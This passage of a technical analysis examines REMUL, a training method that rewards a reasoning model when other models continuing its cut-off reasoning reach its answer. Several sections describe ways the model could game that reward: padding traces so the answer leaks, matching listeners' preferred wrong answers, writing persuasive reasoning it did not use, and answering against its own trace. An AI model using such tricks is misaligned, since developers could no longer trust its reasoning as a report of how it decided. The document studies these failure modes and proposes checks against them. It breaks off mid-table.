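| Strength of the entropy bonus, which keeps outputs varied | 0.001 |
| Speaker temperature | 0.7 |
| Listener temperature | 1.1 for Qwen3, 0.9 for the others |

A higher temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. When Qwen3-14B is the speaker, one of the listeners is the same model, and the higher temperature makes that listener less likely to write what the speaker would have written.

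Developers who build such a loop also have to decide how to handle a listener that runs out of tokens before it answers. The formula counts a missing answer as a mismatch, so the listeners' token limit affects the reward. A tight limit would favour traces that leave the listeners little work to do.

### What the training costs

In three epochs, the speaker writes $1{,}250 \times 3 \times 5 = 18{,}750$ traces. Each trace requires nine listener runs, for a total of 168,750. With batches of 64 questions, each batch needs 2,880 listener runs, and training takes about 60 batches.

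The amount of text generated affects the computation needed more than the number of runs does. If each listener writes about as much after a cut as the speaker did, it writes 75%, 50% and 25% of a full trace for the three cuts, or 1.5 traces in total. Three listeners therefore write 4.5 traces for every one the speaker writes, so generating text would take about 5.5 times as much work as in ordinary GRPO, where only the speaker writes. The listeners also need memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 GB, so three listeners of that size would add about 84 GB to what the speaker needs.

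On the same assumption, the 25% cut accounts for half of the text the listeners generate and the 75% cut for only a sixth. Removing the 75% cut would save little, but it is still worth considering because that cut is the most likely to include the answer.

After training, the developer needs only the speaker, so REMUL doesn't make the finished model more expensive to run.

### Choosing the listeners

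A listener that closely resembles the speaker may fill gaps in a trace as the speaker would, even if other readers could not follow it. Different models are less likely to share the speaker's habits, so agreement among them should be better evidence that the trace is clear. Sivakumaran and colleagues tested this idea with two variants of REMUL. In one, they replaced the three listeners with three copies of the speaker at a higher temperature. In the other, they used a single listener drawn at random from the three models.

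| Qwen3-14B speaker | BBEH accuracy | BBEH hint attribution | ZLB accuracy | ZLB hint attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.3 | 56.7 | 32.6 | 67.3 |
| REMUL, three different listeners | 33.3 | 59.3 | 35.7 | 70.1 |
| Three copies of the speaker | 33.6 | 57.3 | 35.4 | 68.0 |
| One random listener | 29.2 | 56.1 | 32.0 | 68.5 |

BBEH is BIG-Bench Extra Hard and ZLB is ZebraLogicBench, a set of logic puzzles. All values are percentages.

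Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that training needs several listeners of different kinds, and that using a single listener eliminates the gains in both accuracy and hint attribution. This conclusion is too strong for hint attribution on ZLB, where the model trained with a single listener scores 68.5%, above the untrained model's 67.3% and slightly above the model trained with three copies of the same listener.

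The BBEH results are weak evidence because there are only 120 questions, each worth 0.83 points. The accuracy gap between using three different listeners and using one is five questions. In hint attribution, REMUL leads the untrained model by 35 of 59 traces to 34 of 60.

ZLB has 3,259 questions, so its numbers are more reliable. Three different listeners gave 3.7 points higher accuracy than one, a gap about three times the sampling error, although another training run might give a different gap. Three copies of the same listener did almost as well as three different models. Using different models appears to add 2.1 points to the hint attribution score, but these scores are based on roughly 1,250 changed answers, so the difference has a sampling error of about 1.8 points and could easily be chance. On this evidence, using more listener runs improves accuracy, while the case for using different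 models is plausible but weak.

The single-listener variant reduces the number of continuations as well as the number of listeners. With three cuts, its reward counts three continuations instead of nine, so it is noisier. Suppose listeners would match one trace 80% of the time and another 60% of the time. The better trace would get the higher reward 76% of the time with nine independent continuations, but only 54% of the time with three, where 30% of the comparisons would be ties. A fairer test of whether several listeners are necessary would have one listener continue each partial trace three times.

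### Where to cut the trace

Splitting at line breaks usually means splitting by paragraph. Sivakumaran and colleagues also tried splitting by sentence. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points on three of the four benchmarks and didn't change on the murder mysteries. Hint attribution fell by 1.3 points on the murder mysteries and rose by 0.4 on FOLIO, a set of logic questions. REMUL doesn't seem sensitive to this choice.

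What a partial trace contains probably matters more than the unit used to cut it. Reasoning models often reach an answer well before the end of the trace and spend the rest checking it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, had a language model mark each point in a trace where a possible final answer appeared. People who reviewed 100 traces agreed with 94% of the marks. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of REMUL's speaker, the average numbers of tokens before and after the first such answer were:

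| Maths test | Up to the first answer | After it | First answer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition problems | 10,723 | 3,676 | 74% |
| MATH-500, easier problems | 2,522 | 2,345 | 52% |

A 75% cut would therefore include an answer in many traces, and on easy questions a 50% cut might too. The first answer is also usually the final one. Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models propose an answer about eight times per trace, but about 87% of the time they propose only one distinct answer.

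Checking still has some value. Over five maths tests, Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time on average, and its final answers 84.7%. The matching reward could discourage late corrections, because a speaker that finds its mistake in the last quarter of its reasoning may no longer agree with listeners that continued from the mistaken part.

Defining the cuts as shares of the trace creates a loophole. Suppose a 40-line trace first gives its answer on line 32. The longest partial trace ends at line 30, before the answer. If the speaker adds eight lines of checking at the end, the trace has 48 lines and the longest partial trace ends at line 36. All three listeners can now copy the answer, although the reasoning hasn't improved. Cutting by sentence or token leaves the same loophole. REMUL's speaker doesn't seem to have relied on this kind of padding, since its outputs became 1%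 to 8% shorter on three benchmarks and only 3% longer on the murder mysteries. But the answer could have moved forward within a shorter trace, so total length can't rule out that listeners copied it.

*Reasoning Relay* (2025) uses a cutting rule that might be harder to exploit. It adds up the model's log-probabilities for its own tokens and cuts where the running total reaches 25%, 50% or 75% of the final total. Predictable tokens contribute little, so routine checking at the end would move the cuts less than it does when every line counts equally.

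The 25% cut is the least likely to include the answer, but it can still strongly influence the listener's answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that the first step of a trace strongly influences the final answer in Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and that the models recovered from a bad first step less often than people commonly assume. If listeners behave similarly, an early mistake could lead them to the speaker's wrong answer, and the speaker would earn reward for it.

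### Leaked answers

In the book-swapping example, the longest partial trace includes the line "So Dana has the red book." Because the listeners can read the answer there, their three matches at that cut don't measure whether they could follow the reasoning, a problem called answer leakage. Sivakumaran and colleagues describe truncation as removing the speaker's final steps and its answer, but a cut at 75% of the lines leaves in any statement of the answer that comes before it.

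In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much leakage matters when one model continues another's trace. They divided traces from stronger models into ten parts and gave weaker models more and more of each trace. Depending on the condition, the weaker model either had to answer at once or could continue reasoning, as REMUL's listeners do.

The AIME results cover cases where the stronger model was right and the weaker one got the answer at some point. When the weaker model had to answer at once, it first succeeded at or after the point where the answer leaked 94.5% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it first succeeded before that point 88.1% of the time. So listeners can use unfinished reasoning, which supports REMUL's basic idea.

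The result doesn't show how much of REMUL's reward comes from leakage. A listener that can answer before the leak may still copy the answer once it appears. In addition, Cheng and colleagues counted correct answers, whereas REMUL counts answers that match the speaker's, right or wrong.

A developer can check for leakage by marking where each trace first gives the speaker's answer, then reporting the match rate separately for partial traces that include that point and those that don't. If the match rate rises during training only for the traces that include it, the speaker is probably learning to state its answer earlier. For AIME, Cheng and colleagues could search for the number itself. Multiple-choice traces need a language model as a judge, because a trace may mention option B while rejecting it.

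Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a score that also allows for what an observer can work out from the question alone. In their set-up, an observer model tries to predict another model's answer. For each example $i$, let $s_i$ be 1 if the observer predicts correctly from the question and the explanation, $b_i$ be 1 if it does so from the question alone, and $k_i$ be 1 if it does so from the explanation alone. Otherwise each is 0. An example counts as leaking if $k_i = 1$. The score, LAS, is

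$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}(s_i - b_i) + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}(s_i - b_i)\right],$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of non-leaking and leaking examples.

To use LAS with REMUL, a developer would treat the listener as the observer and the partial trace as the explanation. Suppose 900 of 1,000 partial traces leak. In that group, the trace raises the match rate from 85% to 99%, a gain of 14 points. In the other 100, it raises the rate from 60% to 62%, a gain of 2 points. The average gain across all 1,000 traces is 12.8 points, nearly all of it from leaking traces. LAS weights the two groups equally, which gives 8 points.

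The average of the two groups can still hide the most important result, the gain of only 2 points without leakage. A developer should report that gain separately, along with the size of the non-leaking group. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that very frequent leakage can defeat the purpose of averaging the groups equally. Even among explanations written by people, Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% leaked in one dataset and 97% in another.

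The test for leakage would also need a small change. A REMUL trace often restates the question, as line 1 of the book example partly does, so a listener given only the trace might solve the problem itself. Making the listener answer immediately from the trace alone would be a better test of whether the trace already contains the answer.

Hase and colleagues tried training against leakage as well. In one version, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

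$$r = \alpha\, p(\hat{y} \mid x, \hat{e}) - (1 - \alpha)\, p(\hat{y} \mid \hat{e}),$$

where $p$ is the observer's probability for the model's answer $\hat{y}$, $x$ is the question, $\hat{e}$ is the explanation and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The second term penalises explanations that give away the answer without the question. This training was unstable. A different method, which passed approximate gradients through the observer, reduced leakage in one setting from 85.6% to 75.2%, but LAS improved significantly in only one of the four comparisons. Those experiments used small models with short explanations, so they leave open whether such a penalty would work in REMUL.

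Sivakumaran and colleagues report how many tokens the listeners wrote after receiving half of a trace from the Qwen3 speaker. After REMUL training, the listeners wrote about 8% fewer on average, though the change ranged from a 27% decrease to a 25% increase, depending on the listener and the benchmark. Clearer reasoning could explain the average decrease, but so could answers that appear earlier. Sivakumaran and colleagues do not report LAS, or match rates with and without leakage.

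### Answers the listeners would reach anyway

The speaker can also raise its reward by giving the answer that listeners favour, whatever its trace contains. Suppose A is correct, but listeners who see only the question choose B 70% of the time and A 30%. If the trace had no effect on them, answering A would earn an average of $9 \times 0.3 = 2.7$, and answering B would earn 6.3. GRPO would reinforce the wrong answer, and the speaker could learn to predict other models' answers.

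Seeking consensus in this way needn't reduce accuracy on every question. If the listeners' most common answer is usually right, it may make the speaker more accurate, as voting among several models can. But it doesn't make the trace more faithful, because the higher match rate comes from changes in the speaker's answers.

High agreement is also likely before any training. Two of the five BBH tasks have yes-or-no answers. If the speaker and a listener are each right on 90% of such questions and their errors are independent, they agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ without sharing any reasoning. The expected reward is then already 7.4 out of 9, so the trace can make little difference to it.

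A developer can measure how much the trace contributes by also running the listeners on each question without it. Running each listener once per question takes 3,750 runs, or 2.2% of the 168,750 listener runs in training. If the listeners stay fixed, the developer can reuse these results in every epoch. Several runs per listener would give a better estimate of how often each one chooses each answer.

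The right comparison is with the specific answer that the speaker gave. Let $q(a)$ be the share of no-trace runs that end in answer $a$. The trace's contribution is then roughly

$$r_{\text{match}} - 9\,q(a).$$

In the example with options A and B, a trace for A with six matches contributes $6 - 2.7 = 3.3$. A trace for B with eight matches contributes only $8 - 6.3 = 1.7$, despite its higher raw reward. Subtracting the same baseline from all five outputs wouldn't change their advantages, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean.

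This adjusted score is more useful as a check on a training run than as a reward. An answer that listeners never give on their own could gain up to nine points, while B could gain at most 2.7. Training on the adjusted score would therefore favour persuasive arguments for unusual answers, including wrong ones.

A more direct way to check for consensus-seeking is to look at questions that the speaker answered correctly before training but most listeners got wrong when they saw no reasoning trace. If the trained speaker often switches to the listeners' wrong answer on these questions, it has probably learned to match their answers. Sivakumaran and colleagues don't report how listeners perform without a trace, so it is unknown how much of the speaker's reward comes from this kind of agreement.

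Several models can agree on the same wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues had three models continue the same partial trace and accepted the first answer on which they all agreed. Accuracy was lower than the stronger model's own by 4.7 points on AIME, 3.8 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 0.3 on ZebraLogic puzzles. When they accepted an answer only if the models still agreed on it after another part of the trace, the loss fell to 1.5 points on AIME and 1.1 on MMLU-Pro.

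Hase and colleagues limited consensus-seeking by training only the explanation to help the observer, while a separate loss trained the model's predictions on correct answers. This separation is hard in REMUL because the speaker's answer depends partly on its trace. Even if the developer left the answer tokens out of the GRPO update, training could still steer the trace towards the answer the listeners give most often.

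### Persuasive traces that the speaker did not use

A trace can misrepresent how the speaker reached its answer even if it avoids both leakage and consensus-seeking, as with the multiplication written above a copied guess. The listeners would reach the speaker's answer by following the trace's argument, so comparing their answers with and without the trace would make it look valuable.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* that a trace from one reasoning model often leads others to the same answer. They advise caution in treating these explanations as a source of new insight. Their finding means that REMUL's matching rewards can be high for reasons unrelated to how the speaker computed its answer.

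LAS doesn't solve this problem either. Hase and colleagues compared two otherwise similar models that learned to predict answers and explain them. One wrote its explanation after choosing an answer, and the other wrote without being given the chosen answer. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the model that explained afterwards had an LAS score of 4.3, and the other scored −15.8. Knowing the answer made it easier to write an explanation that helped the observer, even though that explanation can't have produced the answer.

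A developer could estimate how easily the listeners follow a false argument by having the speaker write traces that support randomly assigned wrong options, then having the listeners continue those traces as usual. If the listeners ended with the assigned option 80% of the time, their agreement would be weak evidence that an ordinary trace was sound, and even weaker evidence that the speaker had used the trace to reach its answer.

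Testing whether the speaker used the trace requires an experiment on the speaker. Sivakumaran and colleagues report such tests, including early answering, added mistakes and hint attribution. These tests are their main safeguard against traces that persuade listeners but that the speaker did not use.

### Early recoverability counts both ways

The matching reward and early-answering AOC seem to favour opposite traces. An output can earn all nine points only if every listener reaches the speaker's answer from the first quarter of the trace. A speaker that reaches its answer that early gets a low AOC, which counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

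The conflict is easy to see on a graph. Plot the listeners' match rate against the share of the trace they received. The reward divided by nine is the average height of the curve at 25%, 50% and 75%, which is close to the area under it. AOC is the area over a similar curve for the speaker. If the two curves were the same, then approximately

$$\text{AOC} \approx 1 - \frac{r_{\text{match}}}{9},$$

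and raising the average reward from 6 to 7.5 would lower the AOC from 0.33 to 0.17.

The curves can differ because only the listeners are allowed to continue reasoning before they answer. Continuing to reason made a large difference in Cheng and colleagues' AIME results. A trace can score well on both measures if it sets up the problem early but leaves the decisive calculation until later. In the book-swapping example, a listener can finish the swaps from the first two lines, but a speaker that must answer immediately may have to guess.

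Forced answers can also be bad for a reason that has little to do with faithfulness. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that models sometimes do worse with a truncated trace than with no trace, and that this effect was especially strong in DeepSeek-V3.2. The suggested explanation is that the cut leaves the model with variables it has introduced but not resolved. If training made these interruptions more harmful, the AOC would rise even if the speaker relied on its full trace no more than before.

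When Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with the matching reward alone, early-answering AOC rose on three of the four benchmarks and stayed about the same on the murder mysteries. This is some evidence that the speaker didn't earn its reward mainly by giving the answer earlier, but accuracy also fell, which can raise an AOC based on correct answers. Running the speaker and the listeners on the same partial traces, with and without further reasoning, would show whether the two curves had moved apart.

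A developer can learn the most about a trace from the reward when listeners can't solve the question alone and the partial trace doesn't yet contain the answer. Cheng and colleagues collected 494 partial AIME traces that met both conditions and still led the weaker model to the right answer. Nearly half helped mainly by suggesting an approach, and nearly half by supplying intermediate results. Selecting training questions and cutting traces this way would shrink REMUL's training set, but more of the reward would depend on reasoning that the listeners needed.

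## Restoring accuracy after faithfulness training

Training with the matching reward alone lowered average accuracy on the four test benchmarks from 51.3% to 48.1% for Qwen3-14B and from 51.5% to 49.3% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Sivakumaran and colleagues tried two ways to recover this accuracy. One added points to the matching reward for a correct answer. The other left the matching reward unchanged and added a second training stage for the final answer. The two-stage method worked better and became part of REMUL.

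### The balanced reward

If $a$ is the speaker's answer and $g$ the answer in the key, the balanced reward is

$$r_{\text{bal}} = r_{\text{match}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{1}[a = g],$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of listeners, which is 3. A correct answer therefore adds 3 points to a matching reward of up to 9. Sivakumaran and colleagues describe this as rewarding the two aims equally, but correctness accounts for only a quarter of the maximum of 12. The weights would be equal if listeners received one partial trace per output, since the matching reward would then also stop at 3. Perhaps that is where the choice of $\lambda$ came from.

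GRPO responds to differences in reward within a group, so a reward's spread matters as well as its maximum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO's advantage is biased towards whichever reward varies more. In a group of five outputs, the standard deviation is at most 1.47 for the correctness bonus and 4.41 for the match count. But if all five outputs earn about the same number of matches, the bonus can still decide the ranking.

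In the following group, with invented numbers, three outputs are correct and two are wrong.

| Output | Matches | Bonus | Balanced reward | Advantage, matching only | Advantage, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.70 | 0 |
| Correct | 4 | 3 | 7 | −1.28 | −1.12 |
| Correct | 6 | 3 | 9 | −0.12 | +1.12 |
| Wrong | 9 | 0 | 9 | +1.63 | +1.12 |
| Wrong | 7 | 0 | 7 | +0.46 | −1.12 |

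A wrong output ties for the highest total reward, so GRPO reinforces it as strongly as the best correct output. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that when a developer adds rewards together before normalizing them, outputs with the same total get the same advantage, regardless of which rewards make up the total.

The correct outputs average 5 matches and the wrong ones 8, so the 3-point bonus exactly makes up the difference. The average advantage is zero for both kinds of output, and the update favours neither overall. This is still better than using the matching reward alone, which would favour the wrong outputs here. On questions where the listeners are usually right, correct outputs will tend to earn more matches too, so both rewards will favour them.

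### The stalled correctness curve

Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on each reward separately, and both rewards rose. When they combined the two, the matching reward rose more slowly and the correctness reward stagnated. They conclude that the two signals conflict and seem to cancel each other out.

The finished model's average accuracy was 49.8%, down from 51.3% before training, and its average hint attribution was 63.7%, down from 65.9%. Phi-4's averages also fell, by less than a point each. Qwen's hint attribution fell on all four benchmarks even though its matching reward had risen during training. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis that reasoning others can follow is more faithful, although most of the falls are small enough to be due to chance.

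Groups in which all five answers are correct, or all five are wrong, may explain part of the stall. Every output in such a group gets the same bonus, so the bonus cancels out of the advantages. These groups have no effect in the correctness-only run, but in the balanced run they still update the model, in a direction determined only by the matching reward. If the speaker has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, 59% of its groups will have answers that are all correct or all wrong. If it has a 30% chance, about one group in six will contain five wrong answers, and training will reinforce the wrong output that listeners match most often.

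A developer comparing a new run with these curves should count the questions used so far rather than training steps. The published graph extends to 2,500 steps, but the whole run takes only about 60 batches, so a step must be smaller than a batch. The scale of the graph's "normalized reward" is also undefined.

### Other ways to combine the rewards

Sivakumaran and colleagues report results for only one weight, $\lambda = 3$. The reward did badly at that weight, but the results don't rule out that another weight would work. In an appendix, they concede that the relative scaling of the rewards matters.

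*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) combined a reward for correct answers with a reward for reasoning that met written criteria, and tested several weights for the second reward. Accuracy rose as that weight increased to 0.5 and then declined, but it was higher than with plain GRPO at every weight tested.

But changing the weight doesn't always help. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents with an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next, and training collapsed at every weight tested across a tenfold range. When nearly all the variation in reward within a group comes from the extra reward, normalization scales it up to full size no matter how small its weight. REMUL's groups of five answers that are all correct or all wrong are the extreme case, because the matching reward supplies all the variation in them.

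The table shows how three alternatives would treat the invented group.

| Output | $\lambda = 9$ | Separate normalization | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 5 matches | +0.78 | +0.12 | +0.82 |
| Correct, 4 matches | +0.46 | −0.46 | +0.76 |
| Correct, 6 matches | +1.11 | +0.70 | +0.87 |
| Wrong, 9 matches | −0.85 | +0.40 | −1.22 |
| Wrong, 7 matches | −1.50 | −0.76 | −1.22 |

With $\lambda = 9$, a wrong output can at best tie with a correct one, and only when the wrong output has nine matches and the correct one has none. This weight doesn't help in groups where every answer is wrong.

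*GDPO* (2026) proposes separate normalization, which turns each reward into its own advantage before adding the advantages together. It then rescales the sums across the batch, a step the table leaves out. This method breaks the tie at the top, but the wrong output with nine matches still has a positive advantage. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared separate normalization with a plain sum on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, holding everything else fixed. Accuracy stayed at its peak through training with separate normalization, but peaked early and slowly declined with a plain sum. The rewards in that experiment did not include matches with listeners or an answer key, so the result may not apply here.

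A gated reward gives zero reward to wrong answers. The version in the table is $\mathbb{1}[a = g]\,(1 + 0.3\, r_{\text{match}}/9)$. When a group contains both correct and wrong answers, the differences in reward depend almost entirely on correctness. If all five outputs are correct, their rewards differ only by match count, and normalization gives those differences full effect. If all five are wrong, there is no update, so training never reinforces a persuasive trace for a wrong answer just because the alternatives were also wrong. This looks like the most sensible option for REMUL in principle, though a developer would need the correct answer to every training question.

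The formula adapts a reward from Mendi and Bent (2026). *Why2Speak* used it to train Qwen3-8B to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation, giving a bonus for correct decisions that changed when the reasoning was cut short. On a measure that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, the model scored 0.536 before training, 0.520 after training for accuracy alone, and 0.549 after training with the bonus. These differences were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same training, so they don't show that the bonus helped. Zhao and colleagues also required a correct answer for their reward, and found that their model could earn it through shortcuts.

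### Answer-only fine-tuning

The second stage is supervised. It starts from the speaker that has already trained with listeners, and minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(g_k \mid x, t, g_{<k}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $t$ the trace and $g_1, \dots, g_K$ the tokens of the correct answer. The model has the trace as input when it predicts the answer, but the trace tokens themselves add nothing to the loss.

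Sivakumaran and colleagues train a LoRA adapter, the small correction matrix described earlier, with an inner dimension of 32, a scaling factor of 128 and dropout of 0.05. The learning rate is $10^{-5}$, ten times that of the first stage, and there are five passes over the data. By the usual LoRA convention, the correction is multiplied by $128/32 = 4$, so the merged weights are

$$W = W_{\text{faithful}} + 4BA.$$

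Here $W_{\text{faithful}}$ stands for the weights after listener training. The paper's wording is ambiguous because it describes merging the adapter "back into the original speaker checkpoint", but elsewhere uses "original speaker model" for the model before any training. Adding the adapter to those weights would discard the first stage of training, so "original speaker checkpoint" almost certainly refers to the faithfulness-trained checkpoint.

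They argue that this loss corrects the answer without directly altering the reasoning. But the same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so an adapter that changes the answer can also change the next trace, even though the loss included no trace tokens.

This matters for explaining the result. Qwen's average accuracy rose from 48.1% to 53.0% in the second stage. At least three things could produce such a rise:

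- The traces improved as a side effect of the changed weights.
- The traces stayed much the same, but the model more often gave the right answer after a trace that pointed to a wrong one.
- The model more often finished with an answer in the expected format.

A developer can separate the first explanation from the other two by having the speaker from before the second stage write the traces and the speaker from after it write only the answers. If accuracy rises even with the old traces, the improvement is in the answering. Reading the cases that changed would then show whether the model is overriding its reasoning or just formatting its answers better.

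### When the trace points to a wrong answer

Suppose the correct answer is A, but the trace supports B and the model gives A a probability of 3%. The loss on a one-token answer is $-\ln 0.03 = 3.51$. If the trace supports A and the model gives A a probability of 95%, the loss is 0.05. With these losses, if one trace in ten supports a wrong answer, those traces account for about 88% of the total loss.

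The trace is fixed during this stage, so the model can lower that loss only by making A more likely after an argument for B. It can do this by drawing on the question directly, which Jia and colleagues call a prompt-to-answer shortcut. The model may then learn to give answers that contradict its own reasoning, which faithfulness training is supposed to prevent. *CASE* (2026) also fine-tunes on selected tokens, but it uses altered traces to strengthen the path from the trace to the answer and weaken the shortcut.

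The usual precaution is to drop traces that end in a wrong answer. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, as *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) describes it, the model writes a response to each problem and the developer trains it only on the responses with correct answers. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a better trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness when the training examples included only correctly answered questions.

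Sivakumaran and colleagues don't say which traces they used in this stage, or whether they dropped those that led to wrong answers. Their code is public, so anyone reimplementing REMUL can check it for such a filter first.

If REMUL did filter out wrong traces, its accuracy gain is harder to explain. The speaker would already answer correctly after the remaining traces, so the loss would start near zero and leave little to learn. Mendi and Bent ran into this problem when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own naturally written traces that had led to correct decisions, with only the decision in the loss. The model kept writing its reasoning in about 99% of cases but did not improve on the hard ones. Their task differs a lot from logic puzzles, since it has only two possible answers and intervening is right in only about 13% of cases. Still, it is the closest published comparison, and it suggests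 that filtered answer-only fine-tuning is safe but does little to improve accuracy. REMUL's gain of almost five points is easier to explain if wrong traces remained in the data, which is also the case where the risk is greatest.

A third possibility is that the training examples had no traces. Mendi and Bent also trained a model on the decision alone. It got their best score without reasoning, 0.620, but only 0.367 when it had to reason first, well below the untrained model's 0.536. REMUL's accuracy doesn't show that kind of damage. A developer can watch for it by tracking the share of outputs with a complete, non-empty trace that is clearly separate from the answer, as *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) does throughout fine-tuning.

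### Faithfulness before and after the second stage

If the second stage taught the model to override its reasoning, its answers should depend less on its traces afterwards, and the scores moved in that direction. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, early-answering AOC fell from 0.665 to 0.626, losing nearly half of its gain over the untrained model's 0.580. It also fell by 0.005 to 0.021 on the other three benchmarks. Added-mistake AOC fell by about 0.01 on all four.

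The rise in accuracy could explain some or all of the fall in early-answering AOC. On FOLIO, AOC fell from 0.350 to 0.332 while accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.3%. If the curve counts correct answers, the accuracy gain alone would lower the AOC to 0.326, slightly below the reported value. The same calculation doesn't work on the other benchmarks, where the reported areas look too small for a curve that simply counts correct answers.

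Hint attribution also fell on every benchmark, by 0.5 to 2.5 points, but the underlying counts are less worrying. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the share of hint-changed answers whose traces mentioned the hint fell from 61.8% (34 of 55) to 59.3% (35 of 59). The share fell because the hint changed four more answers, while the number of traces that mentioned it rose by only one.

An older study, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), gives some reason to expect a real loss of faithfulness. It paraphrased parts of models' reasoning traces and checked whether the answer stayed the same. After fine-tuning on two question-answering datasets, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generally kept its answer more often, which the study counts as a decline in faithfulness. Fine-tuning had little effect on GPT-4.

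None of these scores is a very good measure of the risk that the speaker learns to answer against its reasoning. A developer could learn more by having a judge read each trace without the final answer and record which option it supports, then counting how often the speaker chooses a different one. If that rate rises during the second stage, and most of the new mismatches are correct answers, the speaker has learned to answer against its reasoning. The check needs no listeners, and the developer could run it on a few hundred questions after each pass over the data.

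### The missing control

Sivakumaran and colleagues report that REMUL improves accuracy over the untrained model. The averages for Qwen3-14B are:

| | Without answer-only fine-tuning | With answer-only fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Without listener training** | 51.3% | not reported |
| **With listener training** | 48.1% | 53.0% |

The experiments do not include answer-only fine-tuning of the original model, so it is unclear how much of the 1.8-point gain over the untrained model comes from the listeners and how much from training on 1,250 questions with an answer key.

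If the missing run reached 54%, listener training would still lower accuracy by a point, and the second stage would have more than made up for the loss. If it stayed near 51%, the gain would depend on having both stages, perhaps because clearer traces make the final answer easier to correct. Both outcomes are compatible with everything in the paper. The comparison should also include the faithfulness tests, since answer-only fine-tuning might change those scores on its own. The run would take little compute, as it needs only a small adapter and no listener continuations.

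It is also hard to tell why REMUL does better than the balanced reward. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from training for the two aims separately. But besides training for correctness after faithfulness instead of alongside it, REMUL uses supervised learning instead of GRPO, changes only an adapter in the second stage, and makes five more passes over the data. Running GRPO with the matching reward and then with a correctness reward would show whether separating the stages is enough.

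*LIFT* (2025) trains for both faithfulness and accuracy in a single supervised stage, which avoids competing reinforcement-learning rewards. Its loss covers the answer and the reasoning that follows an incorrect step, and a separate setting controls the weight of the answer tokens. It also appends the correct answer to some traces, so a developer would still have to check whether that answer follows from the reasoning before it.

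### Training on FOLIO instead

Sivakumaran and colleagues also ran REMUL on 1,000 training questions from FOLIO, the logic benchmark, and compared the resulting model with their default model on FOLIO's test questions.

| Qwen3-14B on FOLIO | Accuracy | Hint attribution | Early-answering AOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.3% | 63.0% | 0.284 |
| REMUL, default data (BIG-Bench Hard) | 77.3% | 64.6% | 0.332 |
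| REMUL, FOLIO data | 83.0% | 61.3% | 0.292 |

Training on the test domain gave much better accuracy but lower scores for faithfulness. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that training data should be diverse.

The accuracy gain over the default data is about 12 of the 202 test questions. It is plausible, since training on similar questions usually helps, but it is only about one and a half times the sampling error. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. Hints changed about 100 answers for the untrained and default models. If the number was similar for the FOLIO-trained model, its hint attribution was about three traces lower than the default model's and about two lower than the untrained model's. If AOC counts correct answers, the rise in accuracy from 77.3% to 83.0% would by itself lower AOC from 0.332 to 0.283, slightly below the actual value of 0.292.

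The second stage could still cause a real loss of faithfulness. Every FOLIO question has the same three options: True, Uncertain and False. Answer-only fine-tuning could teach the model how often each is right, or which kinds of premises usually go with "Uncertain", and the model could use these patterns without stating them in the trace. The five default tasks have more varied questions and answers, so learning such patterns from them helps less on FOLIO.

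The training data changed in both stages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of answer-only fine-tuning from that of listener training. A better design would use FOLIO in one stage at a time, first for answer-only fine-tuning and then for listener training, with the default data in the other stage. If only FOLIO fine-tuning produced the high accuracy and the lower AOC, the developer could test the finished model without a reasoning trace. A large accuracy gain on that test would mean that the model had learned to answer FOLIO questions without reasoning in text.

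## Judging the reported results

Sivakumaran and colleagues tested their finished models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), ZebraLogicBench (ZLB), the murder mysteries in the MuSR benchmark, and FOLIO. They compared REMUL with the untrained speakers, a run trained only for faithfulness using the matching reward, and a run trained only for correctness using GRPO to reward right answers.

Two other methods used for comparison target hint attribution more directly. Direct hint training uses GRPO to reward the speaker for mentioning hints, so the model trains on the test measure itself. MAT-Steer adds fixed vectors to the layer 16 activations while the model runs, without changing any weights. The vectors come from BIG-Bench Hard examples that differ in whether the answer is right, or in whether the trace mentions a hint.

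### Scores for both speakers

Each cell gives hint attribution, then accuracy, in percent. The last column is the average change from the untrained speaker, calculated from the other four columns.

| Qwen3-14B | BBEH | ZLB | MuSR | FOLIO | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.7 / 31.3 | 67.3 / 32.6 | 76.4 / 65.8 | 63.0 / 75.3 | |
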